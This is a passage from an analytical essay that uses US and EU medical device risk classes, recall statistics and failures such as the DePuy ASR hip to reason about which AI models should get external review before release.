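# Deciding which AI capabilities need independent review before release: lessons from medical device classification

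## How medical devices are sorted by risk before sale

Before a company releases a new AI model, someone (the company itself, a legislature or a regulator) has to decide whether the company's own tests suffice or whether an outsider should examine the model first. In *internal evaluation*, the company that makes a product tests it and judges from the results whether it is safe to release. In *external review*, a public or private body that the maker does not control examines the product before release. A *routing rule* determines which products go to external review and which need only internal evaluation.

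For fifty years, medical device regulators have used routing rules to decide how much review a device needs before sale. A "device" can be anything from a tongue depressor to an artificial heart valve, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not try to study them all with equal care. The agency explains in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that more oversight than a device needs would add cost, delay patients' access and draw staff away from high-risk and novel products. But the sorting can go wrong, and some devices that came to market by the lighter routes later injured many people. This makes the system worth studying for anyone who has to write a routing rule for AI.

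### The three classes

The Medical Device Amendments, which became US law on 28 May 1976, directed FDA to put every type of device then on sale into one of three classes, according to how much regulation was needed to give "reasonable assurance" of its safety and effectiveness. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, there are now about 1,700 types, each classified by its risk and its intended use, meaning what the maker offers it for.

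Class I contains device types for which *general controls* are enough. These controls require every device maker to register with FDA, list the product, label it truthfully, follow good manufacturing practice, and report injuries and deaths. Elastic bandages and examination gloves are in class I. Class II contains types for which general controls are not enough, but people know enough about the type to write *special controls* for it. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists special controls such as performance standards, special labelling and patient registries. Powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps are in class II. Class III contains types for which general controls are not enough and there is too little information to write adequate special controls. These devices, such as heart valves, typically sustain life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

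Under the statute, a device's class depends on whether regulators know how to control its risk, as well as on how much harm it can do. An infusion pump can do grave harm if it fails, but it is in class II because regulators know how to control that risk. The same reasoning explains why a type of device that appeared after May 1976 is automatically placed in class III, however harmless it looks, until FDA finds it equivalent to something already in a lower class or reclassifies it (FDA, *The 510(k) Program*, 2014).

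### Exemption

Suppose a small company makes an ordinary electronic thermometer that goes under a patient's tongue. In June 2025, FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2025) exempted certain clinical electronic thermometers from review before sale. If the company's thermometer is among them, the company can start selling it once it has tested it and is satisfied that the readings are accurate, without anyone outside the company judging it first. The company must still follow FDA's other general controls, including reporting injuries.

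Most devices reach the market through an exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) reproduces a government count of more than 50,000 devices that makers listed with FDA between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 67% were exempt, 31% had gone through the middle route, the 510(k), and 1% had gone through full premarket approval. These figures are old, and FDA has since widened the exemptions. In July 2017 alone, it exempted 336 class II product codes (labels FDA uses to track similar devices), according to its *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. FDA has published different figures for the exempt share of class I. Piermatteo's FDA training slides, *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, put it at 93%, while FDA elsewhere gives 74%.

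eCFR's *Limitations of exemptions from section 510(k)* sets the limits for ear, nose and throat devices, and similar regulations cover the other medical specialities. A device is exempt only while it resembles those already on sale within its type. A maker loses the exemption by offering the device for a different purpose, by selling to lay people what only professionals used before, or by changing the fundamental technology, for instance by cutting tissue with a laser where others use a blade. The maker must notice when one of these things has happened and file the paperwork, so the maker is the first to judge whether internal evaluation is still enough.

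### 510(k) clearance and the test of substantial equivalence

The company's next product is a wireless patch that sticks to a hospital patient's skin and takes the patient's temperature every minute. FDA's proposed thermometer exemption left out thermometers that measure continuously, so the patch needs a *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute. The company must notify FDA at least 90 days before it intends to sell the patch, and it cannot sell until FDA has found the patch "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The company chooses that earlier device, called the *predicate*, though FDA may reject the choice.

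FDA works through the comparison as a series of decisions.

The predicate must be legally marketed. It may be a device that was on sale before the 1976 law and never had to go through full approval, one that FDA has moved down from class III, or one that itself came through a 510(k). Our company names an older patch, which does the same job with a cable. That patch may have been cleared by comparison with a still older thermometer, and so on back. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody may ever have assessed the predicate's safety and effectiveness.

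FDA uses the proposed labelling to decide whether a new device has the same intended use as its predicate. A new patient group or disease counts as a new intended use only when it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or makes an existing issue significantly worse, so that comparing the devices is no longer informative. FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue, which its maker then wanted to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The hardware was similar, but the treatment requires a long maze of lesions, which adds a risk of damage to the heart's electrical conduction system, and a clinical study is needed to show whether it cures patients. FDA called this a new intended use and required full approval. Such findings are uncommon and account for about a tenth of all refusals.

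**Do the new device and the predicate have the same technology?** If so, FDA clears the device at this point. Under the statute, a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as different technology. The wireless patch has a battery and a radio where the predicate has a cable, so the review continues.

**Does the different technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** A question counts as different if it did not apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device. For the patch, a reviewer would ask whether the readings are accurate, whether the adhesive harms the skin and whether the data reach the nurse. All of these questions could also be asked of the cabled version, since a loose cable can also stop the data from reaching the nurse. A reviewer could plausibly answer "no different questions" and continue.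 In one of FDA's own examples, a new tool for dissecting embryos uses a laser, while its predicate was mechanical. The laser tool fails this step because no one had reason to ask how heat from the mechanical tool would affect the embryo. FDA says that it rarely refuses a device at this step, although new devices commonly differ in technology from their predicates.

To clear a device through a 510(k) submission, FDA must find that the test methods are acceptable and that the data show the device is equivalent to one already legally marketed. FDA asks for the least burdensome evidence first, starting with a description of the device, then bench tests, then animal or biocompatibility studies. It asks for clinical data only when these are not enough. In 2014, its main device office requested clinical data for fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions. The statute limits FDA to requesting the minimum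 information needed to support a finding of equivalence.

The company cannot pass the test by combining predicates, for example by taking the intended use from the cabled thermometer and the radio from a wireless heart monitor that has a different purpose. FDA calls this a "split predicate" and rejects it. If FDA refuses a 510(k) because the data were insufficient, the company can submit a new one with better data. If it refuses because there is no valid predicate, the use is new, or the technology raises different questions, the device is in class III and cannot use the 510(k) route.

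A 510(k) still requires extensive documentation. According to FDA, the average submission is now over 1,000 pages, more than double its length in 2009.

### De Novo classification and premarket approval

Now the company adds software that warns of a dangerous infection hours before any fever. If no device on the market has this purpose, the product is in class III by default, which may be much stricter than its risk warrants. Congress created *De Novo classification* for such cases in 1997, at first only for devices that had already failed a 510(k). Since 2012, makers have been able to apply directly, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

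FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* says the company must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The request includes bench data, and clinical data where relevant. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in class I or II, publishes any special controls that devices of that type must meet, and allows the device onto the market. A competitor with a similar infection alarm can then name this one as its predicate and file a 510(k). If FDA declines, the device stays in class III.

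Finally, the company builds an implanted sensor that runs a cooling machine on which a patient's life depends, and this device needs *premarket approval* (PMA). It has no predicate for comparison, so the company must present "sufficient valid scientific evidence" that it is safe and effective for its intended use, the standard given in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. That generally means some clinical data. FDA's *PMA Review Process* lists four stages: a check that the application is complete, an in-depth scientific, regulatory and quality system review, a recommendation from an outside advisory committee, and a final decision.

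FDA spent an average of $870,000 to review a PMA in 2005, nearly fifty times the $18,200 it spent to review a 510(k), according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. In a typical year around 2016, FDA evaluated more than 4,000 510(k)s and about 40 original PMAs.

Even a PMA does not guarantee strong evidence. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, summarise an analysis of 123 studies behind 78 heart and vascular devices that FDA approved by this route between 2000 and 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised and 14% were blinded, and about two-thirds of the applications rested on a single study. They point out that blinding is sometimes impossible with a device. Even so, a PMA in general shows at most that FDA asked the right question about the product.

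Class III devices do not always go through premarket approval (PMA). Congress wrote a strict rule for the highest class, but when the system began, FDA temporarily let more than 170 class III types through on 510(k)s until it could either move them to a lower class or require full applications. Over the first ten years, more than 80% of new class III devices came to market by showing equivalence to old ones. Decades later, in 2009, 26 regulations from the original list still awaited a final decision. Metal-on-metal hip implants were among the devices affected.

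### The European system

The EU sorts medical devices into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), but no European regulator approves ordinary devices for sale. The makers of most class I products declare for themselves that the products conform to the law. Under Article 52 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, reproduced on the website MedDeviceGuide, an outside body checks class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. It checks only the relevant aspect, such as sterility, and leaves the rest to the maker.

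For devices above class I, the maker must involve a *notified body*, a usually private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The maker may affix the CE mark, which the product needs for sale, only after this assessment. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 notified bodies. It gave X-ray machines as an example of class IIb, and heart valves and breast implants as examples of class III.

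In 2012, when older directives applied, Kramer and colleagues described notified bodies as granting the CE mark on more limited testing than a PMA would require. The current Regulation requires more clinical evidence than those directives did, according to a 2025 Commission document published by the Council of the European Union.

### What each route corresponds to for AI

| Route | Who judges before sale | The question | Counterpart for an AI model |
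|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (US), self-declaration (EU) | The maker | Does the product meet the general rules? | Internal evaluation |
| 510(k) | FDA | Is it equivalent to an earlier device? | External review of the model's similarity to an earlier one |
| De Novo | FDA | Can known controls manage this new type? | External review of a new kind of model, which later ones may cite |
| PMA | FDA | Is this device safe and effective? | External review of the model itself |

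The comparison between devices and AI depends on the difference between the 510(k) and the PMA. Both are external reviews, but the 510(k) relies on a device's similarity to one already on the market. A reviewer who compares a new AI model with last year's and finds no important difference has learned only that the new model is about as safe as the old one. That finding is very useful if last year's model was thoroughly reviewed, but if it was never reviewed, the reviewer still doesn't know whether either model is safe. People who study devices have long disputed how much weight to give a finding of equivalence, and the same dispute will arise over AI, where developers release new versions often.

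External review also does not have to include external testing. FDA bases its decision on what the manufacturer submits, and the manufacturer normally runs or commissions the studies. Someone who reviews an AI system by reading the developer's test reports is doing external review in the same sense. Whether the reviewer should also run its own tests is a separate decision.

FDA already applies this system to some AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI-enabled devices at about 1,450, most of which came through 510(k)s, and apparently none of which was generative as of June 2026. These devices have a stated medical purpose, and FDA assesses each at a single point in time, expecting it to stay largely unchanged. A frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability available) has no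 single stated purpose, and its developer may change it every few months, so regulators cannot simply copy the device routes.

Anyone writing a rule for which AI needs external review must make several decisions in order, because each depends on earlier ones. The first is whether the rule sorts uses, models, capabilities or companies, and the second is which criteria trigger review. The rule then needs a way to test whether a model meets those criteria, since a model's capabilities can't be known from its description alone. The remaining decisions are whether an earlier model's review can substitute for a new one, who should do the review and how deeply, when it should happen before release, and how to reclassify a model that the rule has put in the wrong place. How strict to be at each step depends a good deal on what happened to medical devices that took less demanding routes to market,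 and the recall record is the place to start looking.

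## What recall studies show about lightly reviewed devices

When a device on the market is found to be faulty or dangerous, its maker recalls it by removing or correcting it, and FDA classifies the recall by the harm the fault could cause. In a class I recall, there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. In a class II recall, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, and in a class III recall, harm is unlikely. Device classes are numbered in the opposite direction, with class I the lowest risk, so a class I recall of a class I device means that a device in the lowest risk class had a fault that could cause serious harm or death.

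FDA's databases also record how each device reached the market, so researchers can compare the routes. Some researchers find that 510(k) devices account for most serious recalls. Others find that a PMA device is several times more likely than a 510(k) device to have one. Both findings can be true of the same devices, although they look contradictory.

### Counting the most serious recalls

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked up the review route for each of the 113 devices recalled from 2005 through 2009 because FDA thought they could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had gone through a PMA, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. The other four were counterfeits and products that had never gone through FDA. Heart and vascular devices were the largest group, with 35 recalls, and 23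 of those devices had 510(k) clearance.

Two months later Diana Zuckerman, the lead author, took the results to a Senate committee. In *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD* (2011), she asked why FDA would classify a device as low or moderate risk and later decide that its failure could kill. She thought most of the failures were predictable. Anyone can foresee that a defibrillator might not fire, or that an inaccurate glucose test strip might lead a diabetic to take the wrong dose.

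Ralph Hall, who studied the same recalls, got nearly the same count: 95 of 118, or 81%, had come through 510(k)s. He drew the opposite conclusion because he looked at recalls as a share of 510(k) devices. According to the summary by Kramer and colleagues, he found that 99.6% of 19,873 510(k) devices had led to no safety recall in the period. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011) reported a similar calculation, which divided Zuckerman's 80 devices by 16,522 and got 0.48%. A Battelle Memorial Institute study, paid for by the device makers' trade association, found serious recalls for 0.16% of 510(k) devices and 0.85% of PMA devices.

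Zuckerman objected to these denominators. Hall had counted submissions, including some that FDA never cleared and some for cleared devices that never went on sale. Battelle had counted every device cleared since 1998, including thousands that had left the market before its recall count began in 2005. Faults also take years to surface. In February 2010 one company recalled more than 70 million tubing sets and catheters from lots going back to 2000.

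These are good reasons to think that the true recall rates were higher than the industry's figures. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that PMA devices were recalled at a higher rate than 510(k) devices, because unsold and withdrawn devices inflate the denominator for PMAs too. Battelle's 510(k) rate would reach its PMA rate only if more than four-fifths of the 510(k) devices were off the market while every PMA device was still on it.

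### The arithmetic of counts and rates

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, avoided much of this trouble by starting with the devices instead of the recalls. They listed all 28,556 devices that FDA cleared through 510(k)s or approved through original PMAs from 2008 through 2017, then followed them to the end of 2019. They expected the 510(k) devices to have a higher risk of recall.

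| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all devices | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Proportion with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 | 16 |
| Proportion with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The 510(k) devices made up about 97% of recalled devices, but they also made up about 99% of all the devices. Because they so outnumbered PMA devices, they would have been the majority of recalled devices almost regardless of how safe they were. Makers recalled 84 PMA devices, so recalling just 85 of the 510(k) devices, or 0.3% of them, would have been enough for a majority.

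The proportions in the table still don't account for how long each device had been on the market, so Dubin and colleagues compared *hazards*. A hazard is the chance that a device not yet recalled will have its first recall within the next short period. The hazard of any recall was 2.74 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44). For class I recalls it was 7.30 times as high (4.39 to 12.13), with a wide interval because only 16 PMA devices had such a recall. Nine years after reaching the market, about 32% of PMA devices and 13% of 510(k) devices had been recalled at least once.

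Dividing Zuckerman's recall count by the number of listed devices leads to much the same conclusion. The number of listed devices, given earlier, comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The comparison is rough because the listings cover 2003 to 2007 and the recalls cover 2005 to 2009.

| Route | Share of listed devices | Share of the 113 most serious recalls |
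|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 67% | 7% |
| 510(k) | 31% | 71% |
| PMA | 1% | 19% |

On these figures, a PMA device was about eight times as likely as a 510(k) device to have a class I recall. The 1% is rounded, so the real ratio could be as low as five or above fifteen. Exempt devices had very few serious recalls for their number, which is some evidence that FDA mostly exempted the right devices.

Newer recall counts follow the same pattern. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* covers 157 devices, of which 71.3% had 510(k) clearance and 28.7% had a PMA. In Dubin's cohort, PMAs accounted for only 3% of new cardiovascular devices.

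### Riskier devices go to stricter review

These findings don't mean that a PMA makes a device more dangerous. FDA sends pacemakers and heart valves to PMA because their failure can kill, so PMA devices would have more serious recalls even if the review did a great deal of good. This is called *selection*, because the regulator chooses the route based on risk, and that risk also affects the outcome. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker when they are admitted.

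One way to see the effect of selection is to compare different devices cleared through the same route. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) followed 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through a 510(k) from 2008 through 2023. Makers recalled 6.2% of them, compared with 11.4% of the 45,182 other 510(k) devices from the same years. Within plastic surgery, the proportion ranged from 4.1% for lasers and other energy devices to 14.6% for implants and fixation hardware, though the latter group had only 41 devices, six of them recalled. After adjustment for time on the market, implants and fixation hardware had 3.64 times the recall hazard of energy devices. All of these products had to meet the same test of equivalence, so the route can't explain the differences. The study included no PMA devices, so it can't show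 whether a stricter review would have helped, but its overall 510(k) recall rate of 11.1% is close to Dubin's.

The class III devices that FDA cleared through 510(k)s give a second comparison of this kind, and clearing them that way was also a failure of the routing rule. The Government Accountability Office (2009), in *Medical Devices*, found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through 510(k)s and approved 170 original PMAs. So more new products in the highest risk class went through the lighter route than through the strict one.

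The 228 submissions covered 24 device types, including certain hip joints and automated external defibrillators. Devices that FDA's databases listed as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients made up 66% of the submissions. In 1994 FDA had singled out four of the types, which accounted for 39 of the clearances, as an unreasonably high risk to public health. By October 2008 FDA had moved four of the 24 types to class II, and makers could still use a 510(k) for the other 20. FDA officials did not give GAO a timetable when asked. In 2011 GAO reported that progress was still limited.

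These class III devices made up under 2% of 510(k) clearances in GAO's period, but Kramer and colleagues report that they accounted for 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices (16%) in Zuckerman's study. The two periods only partly overlap, but the gap is large. It again looks like selection, because all these devices took the lighter route and those in the highest risk class had far more than their share of serious recalls.

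Closing this loophole would have changed the review route for at most those 13 devices. The other 67 were in classes where a 510(k) was the intended route. Some of them may have been in the wrong class, as Zuckerman argued, but a class I recall doesn't prove it. Class II is for risks that regulators think they know how to control, so a dangerous fault in an infusion pump might mean that the controls were inadequate or that one factory didn't follow them. GAO's figures suggest that the potential for harm in class II is large. FDA had flagged a quarter of class II clearances as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk. That was about 2,600 clearances, more than ten times the number of class III clearances that drew the criticism.

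### What counts as a device, and who reports a fault

Before Dubin's study, most published comparisons favoured PMA. Dubin and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Day and colleagues, which found 510(k) devices 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as PMA devices, and one by Somberg and colleagues, which found them twice as likely to have a high-risk recall. Day's team looked only at the twenty companies with the most recalls, and assigned each company's whole output to one medical speciality. Dubin and colleagues attribute the disagreement more broadly to the methods of earlier studies. Most counted recalls without adjusting for the far larger number of 510(k) devices, time on the market or repeated recalls of the same device, and several probably included *PMA supplements* when they counted devices.

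A maker that changes a PMA device files a supplement to the original approval, while a significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new 510(k). A researcher who counts every supplement as a device therefore gets a very large PMA denominator. Somberg's team reported nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, while Dubin's found 310 in ten. Dividing Dubin's 16 PMA devices with class I recalls by 6,000 instead of 310 would lower the PMA recall rate from 5.2% to about 0.3%. That would put it below the 510(k) rate of 0.8%, even though patient outcomes would be the same.

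Dubin and colleagues left supplements out because FDA treats them as modifications and files any resulting recall under the original PMA number. That is consistent with the database, but it makes PMA devices look more prone to recall by comparison. Studies they cite found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so a single PMA entry can collect the recalls of many versions, while each significant new version of a 510(k) device gets its own entry. The factor of 7.30 therefore probably overstates the difference between one version of a PMA device and one version of a 510(k) device, though nobody has worked out by how much. The modifications themselves may also raise the risk of recall. Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA’s approval process puts the safety of heart patients at* describes a study in which high-risk devices were much more likely to be recalled if FDA had accepted modifications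 to their original approval.

AI developers will run into this problem quickly. A developer may update a released model many times under the same name, and a regulator who wants to know the rate of serious incidents has to decide whether to count that as one model or twenty.

Reporting is uneven as well. PMA devices more often come with required follow-up studies, so their faults are more likely to be found. A widely used device collects more reports than a rare one with the same defect. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused, but doctors don't have to, and Zuckerman told the Senate that many don't. FDA received reports of 2,830 device-related deaths in 2006, and she could find no data on how many involved devices cleared through 510(k)s. If faults in lightly reviewed devices more often go unnoticed, the recall rate understates how often those devices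 are faulty, by an unknown amount.

### Comparing the same device types under different rules

A practical way to estimate the effect of the review route is to find device types that FDA moved from one class to another and see whether injuries changed compared with similar types that stayed in the same class. Randomly assigning similar devices to each kind of review and comparing injuries per patient treated would isolate the effect, but no regulator is likely to do this with devices such as heart valves.

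Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied two kinds of reclassification. FDA moved 12 device types from class III to class II on its own initiative, which replaced the PMA with a 510(k), and moved a larger group from class II to class I, which generally removed its review before sale. Rogers compared these with device types that had similar histories, types that treat similar conditions, and types that FDA reclassified only later. He counted the deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events reported to FDA each year, not recalls.

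He found no consistent change in serious events when device types moved from PMA to 510(k), but this is weak evidence that the move was safe. His preferred comparison showed a sizeable rise in hospitalisations that was not statistically significant, and with only 12 device types he could easily have missed real harm. He could link only three of the 12 to data on how often doctors used them, so for the other nine he couldn't tell whether a device was riskier or just used more. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, calls these results "mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

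After device types moved from 510(k) to class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison groups. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but from a base of only 0.2 a year per device type. Rogers could adjust for how much the devices were used in 15 of the device types, and the decline remained.

Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety after review ended to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a maker whose device had been through a 510(k) could often use that as a defence when injured patients sued. Makers of class I devices had no such defence, so they had more to lose from a bad product. Safety improved more among big companies, which are less able than small ones to escape a judgment through bankruptcy. When FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, when makers could no longer use that defence, Rogers found no change in safety. This fits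 his account well, but it leaves open how much of the original improvement came from ending the review and how much from ending the legal protection.

FDA also chose which types to move, and it chose ones it already considered low in risk for their class. The results apply to those types and to others like them, all of which had been on the market for years. Rogers's fitted estimates imply that moving a type from class III to class II increases the share of serious events if the type is younger than about 30 years and reduces it if the type is older. I would not rely on the exact figure, which is based on few cases, but no general-purpose AI model comes from a product type anywhere near that old.

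Mezher (2020), in *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds*, also reports a comparison within the strict route, in which class III devices given an expedited review were more likely to be recalled than those given a standard PMA review, and were recalled sooner. All of these devices were in the highest class, which removes some of the selection bias. Some remains because FDA reserves faster review for promising new devices, and new devices may fail more often however long the review takes.

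### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that FDA has authorised were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which uses a slightly lower total, puts 78% of them in radiology. A typical product marks suspected tumours or bleeds on a scan. Many reached the market with little testing on patients. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that clinical performance studies were reported for about half of the devices they examined, and that a quarter were explicitly stated to have had none. Most of the studies analysed existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials.

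Because the route is almost the same for every device, researchers can ask whether the amount of evidence behind a device predicts whether it will be recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total, most of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical speciality. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. This may be because of pressure to launch quickly, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or because bigger companies sell more units and get more reports.

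They also found that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate they give for all 510(k) devices. That percentage can mislead, because a few devices had many recall events each and many AI devices are too new to have had a later recall. The proportion of devices recalled in their first year, 3.4%, is a better guide. Kramer and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis in which the figure for 510(k) devices in general was 1.3% to 1.5% a year for the first four years. The periods and methods differ, but AI devices do seem to be recalled unusually early.

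A newer study makes the link between recalls and clinical evidence look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
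| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is threefold, but most of it disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. A device with no information about a study then had 1.39 times the recall hazard of one with a study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. They count this as an association because their model gave at least an 80% probability that the hazard was higher, which is a lenient standard. Hardware mattered most. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products, so some of the recalls in these databases that look like AI failures may be hardware failures.

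Problems with use came up for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than problems with the software itself or with its output, although a device could have more than one kind of problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that problems with use may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the ones it was built for. General-purpose models are far more exposed to this risk than a program that reads chest scans, because their users can apply them in new settings every day.

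In their introduction, Ren and colleagues cite Dubin's study for the finding that most recalls involve 510(k) devices, then ask whether faster routes let through more problems. They don't mention that Dubin's hazard ratios show a lower risk of recall for 510(k) devices. People still mistake the number of recalls for a recall rate, fifteen years after the argument over Zuckerman's 113 recalls.

### Using recalls to check a routing rule

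A recall count is still useful for Zuckerman's question, whether FDA recognised the danger when it classified the device, and the recall rate hardly matters for that. For each device that came through a light route and later had a class I recall, researchers can ask whether the people who wrote the rule could have foreseen the fault. If they could, the rule needs another criterion. If the fault was a bad batch from one factory, a stricter route might have made no difference. Battelle attributed about half of the serious recalls to flaws in design before sale and 29% to manufacturing, so perhaps half were of a kind that a better review could have caught.

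Deciding how much stricter review should be requires recall rates. In Dubin's cohort, 216 of the 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k)s later had a class I recall, or about one in 130. Putting all of them through a PMA instead would have added about $24 billion in review costs over ten years, based on FDA's 2005 costs of $870,000 for a PMA and $18,200 for a 510(k). That is some $110 million for every device that later had a class I recall, excluding the makers' own costs and the delay to patients. It also would not have prevented every recall, since 5% of the devices that did go through a PMA had a class I recall. Sending everything to the strictest review is a poor use of reviewers. It would be far more useful to have a rule that could select in advance even a tenth of devices, if that tenth included most of the dangerous ones. The differences between implants and lasers suggest this is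 possible.

Even perfect recall rates would not measure injuries. Dhawan's study includes a class II recall of two lasers whose label lacked a required warning symbol and a class I recall of tissue expanders, with 4,026,287 units in commerce, over a link to a cancer of the immune system, and each counts as one recall. A recall's class can also be a poor guide to harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that a metal-on-metal hip with only a class II recall did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a class I recall. They also note that the maker of the Essure birth control implant withdrew it without any formal recall.

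Checking an AI routing rule in this way requires a list of every model released, including the ones that caused no trouble, with the route each took and some measure of how many people used it. Incident reports alone would provide a numerator, like Zuckerman's, but no denominator. The regulator would have to start the list when the rule takes effect, because a model's usage is very hard to reconstruct after its developer has replaced it.

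## How four devices failed after light review

Individual cases can show how a dangerous device got past the people who were supposed to check it, which recall rates can't. The four cases here are an artificial hip, a mesh implant, an endoscope and a wire in the heart, each of which harmed many patients. For each device, the main questions are why it took the route it did, what nobody was required to ask, how many patients had the device before the harm came to light, and whether a fuller review would probably have found the fault. All four are well known because they failed, while thousands of other devices took the same routes without trouble, so these cases can show how a routing rule goes wrong but not how often.

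### The DePuy ASR hip

Most artificial hips have a metal ball that turns in a plastic cup, and over the years the ball wears the plastic away. Surgeons hoped that a metal cup would last longer in younger, more active patients, because in theory a film of fluid keeps two very smooth metal surfaces from touching. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made a metal-on-metal hip called the ASR in two forms. The resurfacing version capped the top of the patient's own thigh bone, and the ASR XL replaced the whole joint.

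Metal-on-metal hips were on sale before 1976, so FDA had to classify them. In 1982 an advisory panel suggested that a performance standard would control their risks. According to FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Two Class III Preamendments Devices* (2013), the agency disagreed, and in 1987 it put the hips in class III because it knew too little to rely on such a standard. They were among the old class III types for which makers could keep filing 510(k)s until FDA issued a second order. In 2001 another panel voted five to two against moving the hips down to class II. Its members thought that patient follow-up was inadequate and that nobody knew what the unusually small metal particles from these joints did inside the body. FDA agreed and kept the hips in class III, but it still didn't issue the second order, so makers went on filing 510(k)s.

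In Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System Recall* (2012), DePuy's president, Andrew Ekdahl, says FDA cleared the XL in 2005. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) gives the date as July 2008. The dates probably refer to different submissions, because FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists a later 510(k) that only added larger sizes to a system FDA had already cleared. DePuy did no clinical study for either submission.

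On this route, DePuy had to show that the XL resembled earlier hips. Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of such comparisons back through 95 devices. DePuy didn't have to show how the hip wore inside a person. It measured wear on laboratory simulators, and FDA later wrote that such tests can underestimate the wear of metal hips by a factor of ten.

The resurfacing version of the same hip went through the strict route, which allows a rare comparison. *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ (Cohen, 2011), explains that FDA regarded resurfacing as a new technique and required a PMA with a clinical study. During the study, FDA asked DePuy why an experienced surgeon had the highest rate of fractures. Over two years 4.9% of the resurfacing patients had a fracture, when practised surgeons should see no more than 1% a year. In August 2009 FDA told DePuy that it would need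 significant additional data, and the company withdrew its application. Ekdahl called this "purely a business decision", citing falling demand for resurfacing and the expense of the new data. FDA never approved the resurfacing ASR, although some American surgeons used it anyway. It had approved a rival metal-on-metal resurfacing hip in 2006, so the strict route did not block every device of this kind.

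The same study might not have kept the XL off the market. The fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, which the surgeon cuts away in a total hip replacement, so XL patients could not have had them. The XL failed because metal debris destroyed the soft tissue around the joint, and in some patients the trouble did not start until about two years after surgery.

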